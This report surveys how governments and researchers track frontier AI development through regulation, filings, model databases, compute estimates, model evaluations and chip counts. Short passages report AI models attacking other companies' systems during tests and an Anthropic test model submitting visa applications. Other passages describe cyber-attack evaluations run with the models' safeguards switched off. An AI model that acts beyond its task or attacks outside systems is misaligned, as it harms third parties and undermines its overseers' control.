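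For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). It can also interview company staff during an investigation, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*.

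The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In the first, the office asked developers of advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had not published training-data summaries and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. A company that ignores such a request or gives misleading answers risks a fine.

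The Commission did not at first name the recipients of its information requests. They included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, and Chinese companies, according to Arab48. The Commission was still reviewing the replies in October. It had therefore begun to question companies that avoid contact with it, though it presumably already knew of them because they offer models in Europe.

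Incident reports seem to be working better. In July 2026, before telling the public, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission that their models had attacked other companies' systems during tests, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. Commission officials called these briefings voluntary. The Commission has also published a form for reporting serious incidents (MLex, *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*).

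The AI Office needs outside leads to find a model that its developer has not declared. It has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and can act on alerts from its 60-member scientific panel, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. If the Commission learns of a systemic-risk model that nobody has reported, it can designate the model on its own initiative. The office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That is probably enough people to read the filings of a few dozen companies, but not to search worldwide for hidden training runs.

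Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that serve only military, defence or national-security purposes from the office's oversight, whether a ministry or a private company builds them. A company that sells one model to both banks and armies still has to notify the office, but a defence ministry that builds a classified system for its own use does not, even if the training run is far above the threshold.

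### The American reporting rule of 2023

For a little over a year, the United States had the broadest reporting duty of any country. President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, to require reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Each company had to report on the training, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was only 10^23 FLOP, so a new model trained with as much compute as ESM3 would have exceeded it about tenfold.

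The order also covered hardware. Anyone who acquired a cluster able to perform 10^20 operations per second had to report its location and total computing power. At the H100's peak speed for 8-bit numbers, that comes to:

10^20 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 50,500 H100-equivalents

The threshold corresponds to about 101,000 chips when counted at the slower 16-bit speed. The government would have learned from such reports where the largest data centres were and who owned them, including any not yet used to train a model.

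In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring these reports every quarter, covering activities planned for the next six months. It never completed the rule. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and no federal law has replaced it. The government did not publish the reports it had received, so outsiders cannot judge whether they revealed anything new. Most of the companies were already well known, so the information about their plans and sites was probably more useful than their names.

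### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

The Trump administration has since asked companies for similar information, though no general law compels them to provide it. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

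The government probably sees most leading American models before the public does, because few companies would risk a similar order. Little of what it learns reaches anyone else. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The scheme also depends on a planned release, so a company that doesn't plan to release its model has no obvious time to tell the government about it.

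On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board to which the team and the auditor report. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, though its text allows that the measures could one day become law. According to Hindustan Times, Trump called it "morally binding" and spoke of companies policing themselves.

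The Super Intelligence Force, a new task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, wants companies to report to it directly. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that its leaders warned companies in October that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. One of them, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards). The group's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

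The task force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, so its 120 days run until mid-February 2027. It did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting. Companies have good reasons to comply with a request from the country's top intelligence official, but the warning covers only incidents, so it would not include a model that causes none.

### California and New York

The most detailed binding rules in the United States come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including compute used for later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, is above $500 million.

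These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report whenever they release a new frontier model. They must also address the risk that a model does harm inside the company. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that SB 53 expressly covers the internal use of frontier models, whereas the EU's law never clearly mentions it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

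All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law keeps incident reports and internal-use summaries out of public records. The office may pass them to the federal government, and from 2027 it will publish an anonymised yearly summary of incidents. Only a few companies have to report, so a summary that hides their identities will have to leave out most of the useful detail.

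New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law on thresholds and internal use, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting most safety incidents. Large developers will also have to identify themselves and their main owners in a statement filed with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. This is closer to a register of developers than anything in California's law, though it will omit companies that do no business in New York.

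State laws may not last. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. If the courts or Congress overturned these two laws, no US law would require developers to report on models they use internally.

### China's filings

China publicly lists more AI services than any other government. Its Interim Measures, which took effect in August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. An app built on a model another company has filed needs only a simpler local registration. By the end of 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had listed about 750 filed services and more than 430 registered apps, up from 302 and 105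 a year earlier.

Each entry on the main list gives the service's name, the company, the province and the date. The first services approved, in August 2023, included those from Baidu, ByteDance, Zhipu and the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. An outsider can use the list to spot new entrants and see where they are based. But the entries omit a model's size, compute and test scores, and many belong to firms that adapted an existing model for customer service, medicine or education. Outsiders can therefore learn very little from this long list about which developers are near the frontier.

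The authorities see much more. The application includes an account of the training data and the results of safety tests, and the national standard for these tests focuses on political and other forbidden content. Regulators can also inspect training data and algorithms and ask how workers labelled the data. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that this lets officials examine how a company trained the underlying model, even though the duty to report arises from offering a service to the public. But no outside evaluator has a continuing role in a Chinese laboratory during training.

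Zhao notes that a company that only posts its model weights online may not count as providing a service to the public, so the rules may not cover it. Most well-known Chinese developers also run a chatbot, so they appear on the list anyway. The rules also exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public, which leaves out internal and military models.

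Beijing could also learn more about technology that leaves the country through separate export controls, which it proposed on 16 October 2026. They cover 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that is already public is exempt. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Officials would learn which companies are setting up models abroad, and where, but these records would not include models that stay on servers in China.

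### South Korea and Britain

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to assess and reduce the models' risks, set up a system for handling safety incidents and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. A government decree adds other conditions for a model to be covered, including that it uses the most advanced technology. When the law took effect, officials said they knew of no Korean model that met all the criteria.

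A large foreign company without a Korean office has to name a local agent to submit the results for it. A company counts as large if, for example, it has at least a million daily users in the country. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The law exempts AI that serves only national defence or security. For now, it gives the government a legal basis to question OpenAI or Google but puts very little pressure on them to answer.

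Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, imposes no equivalent duty on developers. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with them, so what the British government learns depends on the companies' goodwill.

### A model that stays inside the company

These laws differ most over a model that its developer never sells. Suppose that an American company with offices in California, New York and Paris trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, well above every threshold. On 100,000 H100 chips at 40% of peak speed, the run takes:

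3 × 10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 0.4 × 1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 3.8 million seconds ≈ 44 days

The run starts on 1 February 2027 and ends in mid-March. From 1 April the company's engineers use the model to write software and design its successor. The company has more than $500 million in revenue and no plan to release the model.

| Government | Would it learn of the model? | When |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes, if the company plans to sell it in the EU; disputed if only staff in Paris use it; otherwise no | By mid-February at the latest, if it plans to sell |
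| California | Partly, through a summary of internal risks | By about the end of June |
| New York | Partly, in much the same way | By about the end of June |
| US federal government | No legal duty | Before a release, or after an incident |
| South Korea | Probably not | Probably only once the company offers it there |

California's government is the most likely to receive any information, but the law does not require the summary to name the model or give its compute. State officials might learn that the company uses frontier models for research and considers the risk acceptable, without learning that this model exists. A company with less than $500 million in annual revenue would not have to send the summary, so a start-up with billions from investors and nothing yet to sell could train a very large model without reporting it this way.

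Under the 2023 federal order, the Commerce Department would have learned about the run while the company was still planning it. Today federal officials would have to rely on the company's cooperation or their own intelligence gathering.

In the European case, the notification duty depends on whether internal use counts as putting a model on the market. Pistillo sets out the argument that it can. The Act covers companies that put an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A system here means a model plus the software that lets people use it. The Act's preamble adds that a model counts as being on the market when its developer builds it into such a system and puts the system into service. On this argument, the duty would apply if the Paris engineers used the new model through an internal coding assistant.

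The company would have good arguments that the Act does not apply. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Another clause exempts AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. The preamble also excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo treats the question as open but concludes that the Act could cover much internal use, though not models used solely for scientific research.

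The hard case is therefore a model whose main purpose is to help build better models. That work is scientific research in a sense, but it is also ordinary product development because the company intends to sell the results. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, a company would have a reasonable legal argument for not reporting such a model to the Commission. It could avoid the dispute by giving access only to staff outside Europe and keeping the model's output outside Europe.

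A Chinese company in the same position would not have to file anything with the internet regulator until it offered the model to the public. Chinese officials might well hear about the model informally, but foreign governments would see no new entry on the public list.

These delays matter because companies use models before releasing them. According to Pistillo, OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. Pistillo also cites an estimate that companies' internal models are on average about two months ahead of public ones. A two-month lead could begin and end between two of California's quarterly summaries.

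### Whether to publish the reports

Developers have reasonable grounds to want these reports kept secret. Competitors can infer how much a company is spending and when to expect its next product from the size and date of a training run. A description of an unreleased model could also help thieves choose a target, which is especially worrying if the model is good at hacking. Companies may admit mistakes more readily in private. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission on their incidents before going public, and might have waited if officials published every message as soon as they received it.

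There is also a strong case for publication. MLex's *Civil society, academics ask to enhance transparency in EU code* (2025) reports that in July 2025 a group of academics and civil society organisations argued that the EU's code of practice should make more of developers' risk documents public, and that this would be consistent with the AI Act. Outsiders could use published filings to catch errors. Independent researchers already estimate the training compute of many models, so they could compare their figures with an official list and ask why a model was missing. Publication would also help other governments, most of which have no power over American or Chinese developers and get no help from confidential reports to Brussels or Sacramento. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators only under agreements that keep it confidential.

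The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a list of names would reveal far less than the reports themselves. The case for secrecy is weak for models already on sale. Their existence is already public, and the Commission could publish each model's name, its developer and the date of the notice without exposing a trade secret. The EU's lawmakers evidently thought so when they required the list.

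Publishing notices about unreleased models is harder, because announcing a model could prompt rivals to speed up and could give a company another reason to argue that its internal models fall outside the law. A regulator could keep the notice secret at first and publish the name at release or after a fixed period, such as a year. That would be too late for a foreign government worried about the next few months, but outsiders could later check whether the developer had reported on time.

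## What papers, model databases and tests of released models show

Regulators keep most of what developers tell them confidential, so outsiders rely heavily on what developers choose to publish. Researchers write more than a quarter of a million AI papers a year, and companies release models that anyone can test. Universities and independent groups count the papers and models to compare countries, while government institutes test the models to find out what they can do.

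### Papers, patents and investment

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) runs one of the broadest trackers, the *Country Activity Tracker*, an online dashboard that compares countries by their AI papers, patents and investment. It draws on more than 270 million scholarly articles and on filings at 52 patent offices, according to ETO's *Keeping up with AI around the world*. ETO picks out the AI-related items and links each paper to the countries where its authors work.

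Inventors often patent the same invention in several countries. ETO counts these filings as one, under the country where the inventor filed first. The investment figures cover private deals such as venture capital and leave out publicly traded companies, so they omit the spending of Google and Alibaba. They would also omit any investment in the Chinese developer Z.ai since it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

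ETO warns that its figures for recent years are incomplete, because papers and especially patents take time to reach the databases. Its sources are mostly in English and miss many Chinese-language papers. The tracker is therefore a good guide to which countries have a large research base, but a poor one to what a particular developer is building now.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, part of a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, credits China with 17.8% of AI papers in 2024, Europe with 11.1%, India with 7.6% and the United States with 7.3%. The database it used gave no country for 39% of the papers. If those papers are spread across countries in the same way as the rest, China's real share is about 29% and America's about 12%.

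### How a model gets into Epoch AI's database

Papers are a weak guide to who builds the best models, so Epoch AI keeps a database of models. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* requires that reliable documents show the model exists, that the model learns from data, and that someone has trained it. By June 2026 the database held 3,545 models.

Epoch AI marks a model as notable if it meets at least one of several tests:

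- more than 5,000 citations
- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance of its time on a recognised task
- a training cost above $1 million, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher
- historical importance, or similar significance in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff

In a later count by Epoch AI, 1,128 of the 3,731 entries qualified, or about 30%. Staff find new models by following the news, company announcements and test results. They usually add a famous model within days, but a less prominent one can take months.

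The notable models in Stanford's report come from this database. For 2025 the report lists 50 from the United States, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea, with one each from Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong. OpenAI produced 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. The UN panel's higher counts for the same year probably come from a later version of the database, since Stanford used a copy from February 2026 and Epoch AI keeps adding older models.

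### Estimating compute that developers don't disclose

Many developers no longer say how much compute they used, so Epoch AI has to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three methods. One starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve, typically 30% to 50% in large runs. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that its image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. Assuming 30% of peak speed, that gives:

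2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Epoch AI prefers to count the operations directly if the developer has published the model's size and the amount of training data. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it. Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and that it trained the model on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

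6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Analysts can also check these two methods against each other. Meta said the training took 30.8 million hours of H100 time. To perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, the chips would have had to run at about 35% of their peak 16-bit speed, which is within the normal range. If a developer greatly understated its use of chips or data, its figures would probably be inconsistent.

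When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. It fits a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then uses that curve to estimate the compute of the undisclosed model. The estimate could be too high for a distilled model, which may score better than its own training compute would suggest.

Epoch AI attaches a 90% confidence range to each estimate. The range is a factor of 3 either way for the best-documented models, 10 for less certain ones and 31 for those Epoch calls speculative. A model with a speculative estimate of 10^26 FLOP could therefore have used anywhere from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27, which might put it below the EU's reporting threshold or far above California's. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI.

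### Why the rankings disagree

Either the United States or China can rank first, depending on what is counted. Most of the figures below come from Stanford's report, and its totals for private investment are as reported by The Next Web (2026).

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI papers, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% |
| Share of citations to AI papers, 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 46 | 41 |
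| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |

China's lead in papers partly reflects the size of its university system. The American lead in investment is partly due to counting only private investment, which excludes the state funding that plays a larger role in China. The list of most-cited papers is closer to a measure of influence, and the American lead on it has shrunk since 2021, when the United States had 64 papers to China's 33. The two countries' best models also perform similarly. In March 2026 the top American model led by 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

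Some organisations combine such measures into a single score for each country. Haag (2026), in *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, warns that the choice of weights can bias these indices. Suppose an index used only papers, notable models and private investment, and divided the points for each measure between the United States and China in proportion to their totals. The United States would get 29% of the points for papers, 62.5% for models and 96% for investment. With equal weights, it would lead by about 62 points to 38. China would lead if papers counted for more than about 58% of the score and the other two measures shared the rest equally.

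### Counting projects by their goals

Before large language models became widely known, researchers at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, looked for projects aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects. In 2017 Seth Baum searched the research literature, websites and earlier lists, and found 45 projects in 30 countries. He recorded each project's size, host institution, stated goals, work on safety and military connections, and whether it published its code. A second survey in 2020, by McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum, found 72 projects in 37 countries.

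The surveys correctly identified DeepMind and OpenAI as two of the largest projects. In 2017, the third in that group was the Human Brain Project, a European neuroscience programme that ended in 2023 without producing a frontier model. Anthropic and DeepSeek did not exist when either survey was done. A list based on stated goals can include projects with little chance of success, and it misses projects that do not disclose their goals. The surveys found few projects with military connections, but they could only find public ones.

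### How governments test other countries' models

A released model is better evidence than a statement of intent because testers can check its abilities themselves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says the tasks of its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) include assessing the AI systems of America's adversaries.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, CAISI downloaded the weights that Z.ai had released in June 2026 and ran the model on its own servers. This meant that CAISI could be sure which model it was testing and that Z.ai could not see the questions. CAISI first reproduced some of Z.ai's published results to make sure that it had set the model up properly. It then gave GLM-5.2 both public and unpublished tests and compared the results with those of American models.

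CAISI puts all the models on one scale. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, so if one model solves half the tasks, a model 400 points higher would solve about 91%. On this scale GLM-5.2 was roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In hacking it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older.

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model must rewrite programs in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8. Both models scored about 91% on GPQA, a public set of hard science questions.

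A developer can tune a model for public tests or accidentally train it on the questions, which may explain part of this difference. GPQA is also too easy to separate the best models, so the two results alone prove little. *How far behind are open models?* provides broader evidence, comparing results on 17 tests. Open-weight models trailed by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on private ones.

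CAISI had earlier tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Digital Today reports that CAISI used nine tests in five areas and found the model similar to GPT-5 from August 2025.

CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in showing that American models are ahead, but anyone with enough hardware can download the Chinese models and repeat the public tests. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested GLM-5.2 and put it four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

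The two institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes call these results preliminary, and their overall hacking score for Kimi K3 is based on a single set of 41 tasks.

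Test results are best read as a minimum, because a model that fails a test may still have the ability. Better tools, more time or human help may raise its score. In a British test published in December 2026, two OpenAI models broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the testers had switched off the models' safeguards and noted that better tools or a larger budget could improve the results further.

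### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so analysts often use the gap between open-weight and closed models as a rough measure of the gap between China and the United States. They usually count the months from when a closed model first reached a given score to when an open-weight model matched it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models, using scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind.

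Other estimates range from about four months to eight. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average lag of four months between January and May 2026 on an index that combines many tests, up from about three months in October 2025. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated a lag of 4.4 months in the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the lag in hacking was six to seven months in October.

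| Who made the estimate | Date in 2026 | What they measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May | General ability, average of the leading open-weight models | 4 months |
| Mozilla | September | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | July | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | May | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
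| Barry | October | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability when the frontier is moving fast. In late November, Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* reports that Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July to ninth by September.

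Ordinary users see much less of a difference. The website Arena asks people to choose between two anonymous answers and rates the models based on their votes. In November, a Google model ranked first with 1,527 points and the best Chinese model ranked 22nd with 1,488, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). A 39-point difference means users would prefer Google's model about 56% of the time. Many everyday questions are too easy to show which model is stronger.

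Even in hacking, the result depends on the test. In November, the testing company Vals compared a DeepSeek model with a restricted OpenAI model on two simulated break-ins. The DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives and the OpenAI model 81%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. In the harder break-in, which required moving from one company's network into another's, DeepSeek met 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI 27. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model.

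All these comparisons use models the testers could access. Closed developers sometimes hold back their strongest models, so the true gap is probably wider, as Edwards and Emberson (2026) point out in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. A Chinese developer could also keep a better model private, so the open-weight gap is a reasonable guide to the gap between the two countries only while leading Chinese companies keep releasing their best models.

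A test score also can't show how a developer achieved it. In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation of American models, according to The Korea Times. Beijing rejected the accusation and said many AI companies use distillation. If the agencies are right, the tests measure Chinese models' abilities fairly accurately but overstate how well their developers would do without American models to learn from. Tom's Hardware suggests the lag could grow to nine months as American companies block distillation and Washington tightens the rules on renting chips.

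### What developers still disclose

Developers publish less about how they build their models than they used to. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 80 were released without their training code, and only four had fully open code, according to Stanford HAI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, the amount of training data and training time for several of their largest models. The largest reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, probably because the companies with bigger models no longer report their counts.

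American developers have also stopped reporting their training compute, so Stanford's comparison of American and Chinese compute in recent years relies on estimates. Outsiders often know more about the compute used to train Chinese models, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters. If the developer also states the amount of training data, outsiders can calculate the compute with one line of arithmetic.

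The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their data, compute, models and users. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, but only part of the fall reflects greater secrecy, because the researchers also changed the questions and the list of companies. A company's openness is a poor guide to how advanced its models are. IBM came first with 95 but is not among the leading developers of frontier models, while xAI, which trained the largest model in Epoch AI's records, tied for last with the image company Midjourney at 14.

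### Who is missing from the data

Papers, databases and tests all depend on someone deciding to publish. This mattered less when the leading companies described their main advances in papers. Industry produced 17 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2021 but only six of the top 100 for 2024, according to Stanford HAI, even though companies now build over 90% of notable models. So a ranking based on papers increasingly measures university research.

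When researchers suddenly stop publishing on a subject, it can be a sign of secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. The same reasoning is weaker for AI, because companies have ordinary commercial reasons to stop publishing, and treating every silent laboratory as a secret weapons project would raise many false alarms.

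North Korea shows how much researchers can learn from papers alone. In January 2024 Hyuk Kim, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, reviewed the country's AI research for the website 38 North. North Korean scientists had written about using machine learning to keep nuclear reactors safe and to run a wargame simulation, and some had worked with colleagues in China. The country had set up an AI research institute in 2013.

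The papers show that North Korea has trained researchers and that some of them work on problems of military interest. They don't show how many chips the researchers have or whether the army uses their methods. The government decides what its scientists may publish, so the most sensitive work is probably missing. A lack of papers on frontier models would therefore be weak evidence that North Korea has no project to build one. The difficulty of obtaining chips is a better reason to doubt that such a project exists.

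China publishes far more, but foreigners can now read less of it than before. In spring 2023 CNKI, the country's main academic database, cut many foreign universities off from its dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Around the same time, users abroad lost access to parts of Wind, a financial data service, and to commercial databases of company records. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had acted partly because of American think-tank studies based on these kinds of open sources. Some of the studies came from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which runs ETO. The center had used public purchasing records to study what AI equipment the Chinese army was buying.

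These restrictions affect some kinds of developer more than others. Chinese AI companies want foreign users, so they still post model weights and technical papers publicly. University laboratories and military suppliers have less reason to do so, and foreign analysts learned about many of them from dissertations, company records and purchasing notices. Outsiders can follow Moonshot or Z.ai almost week by week, but they can probably see less of China's state-funded research than they could in 2023.

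## What chip sales, trade records and cloud rentals show

A laboratory that stops publishing papers still needs chips. Five companies (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei) design the large majority of the world's AI chips. All but Huawei are publicly traded, so they must report what they earn and spend. Analysts use these reports to estimate how many AI chips exist and, less precisely, which countries have them.

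### From company accounts to a world total

Chip designers rarely say exactly how many chips they sell. Epoch AI estimates the number for Nvidia and AMD by dividing their reported revenue among chip models, then dividing each model's share by its price. Suppose a company earns $30 billion from AI chips in a quarter, and analysts think the average chip sold for $30,000. They would estimate that it sold about a million chips. If the true average was $36,000, it sold only about 833,000.

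Google and Amazon design chips mostly for their own data centres, so their accounts show no comparable sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the number of Google's chips from the business of their supplier Broadcom. Its figures are most certain for Nvidia, which has disclosed some shipment totals, and least certain for Amazon. Most of its 90% ranges extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. Epoch AI can also check its sales estimates against the supply of parts, as its *AI chip components documentation* explains. If the estimated number of chips would need more memory than manufacturers produced, the estimate is too high.

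By this method, chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips worldwide by the end of 2025. The total includes chips that are not yet installed and chips that have worn out, though the worn-out ones make little difference because most of the stock is new. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

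Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) breaks this stock down by owner. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together hold over 70%, and Google alone holds about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing capacity, so a list of owners leaves out two of the leading developers.

### Counting China's chips

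The most detailed public estimate of a single country's computing capacity is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. It adds up the capacity that Chinese companies had acquired from four sources by roughly the end of 2025.

| Source | Estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | How many of Nvidia's older chips went to China |
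| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | How much smuggling nobody has detected |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | How fast Huawei's chips are, and how many exist |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | How much cloud companies rent to Chinese customers |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

China's legal chip imports are the easiest to count because the sellers are public companies and made several chips specifically for the Chinese market. China bought about 1.5 million of one of these, Nvidia's H20, before the US restricted it in April 2025. Because an H20 has about 15% of an H100's peak speed, these chips equal 224,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). But the H20 has unusually fast memory, which makes it good at running trained models, so H100e understates its usefulness.

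Chinese-made chips have the opposite problem. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e, but outsiders have not thoroughly tested its chips in large clusters. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. A data centre with 100,000 H100e of Huawei chips probably does less work than one with 100,000 H100s.

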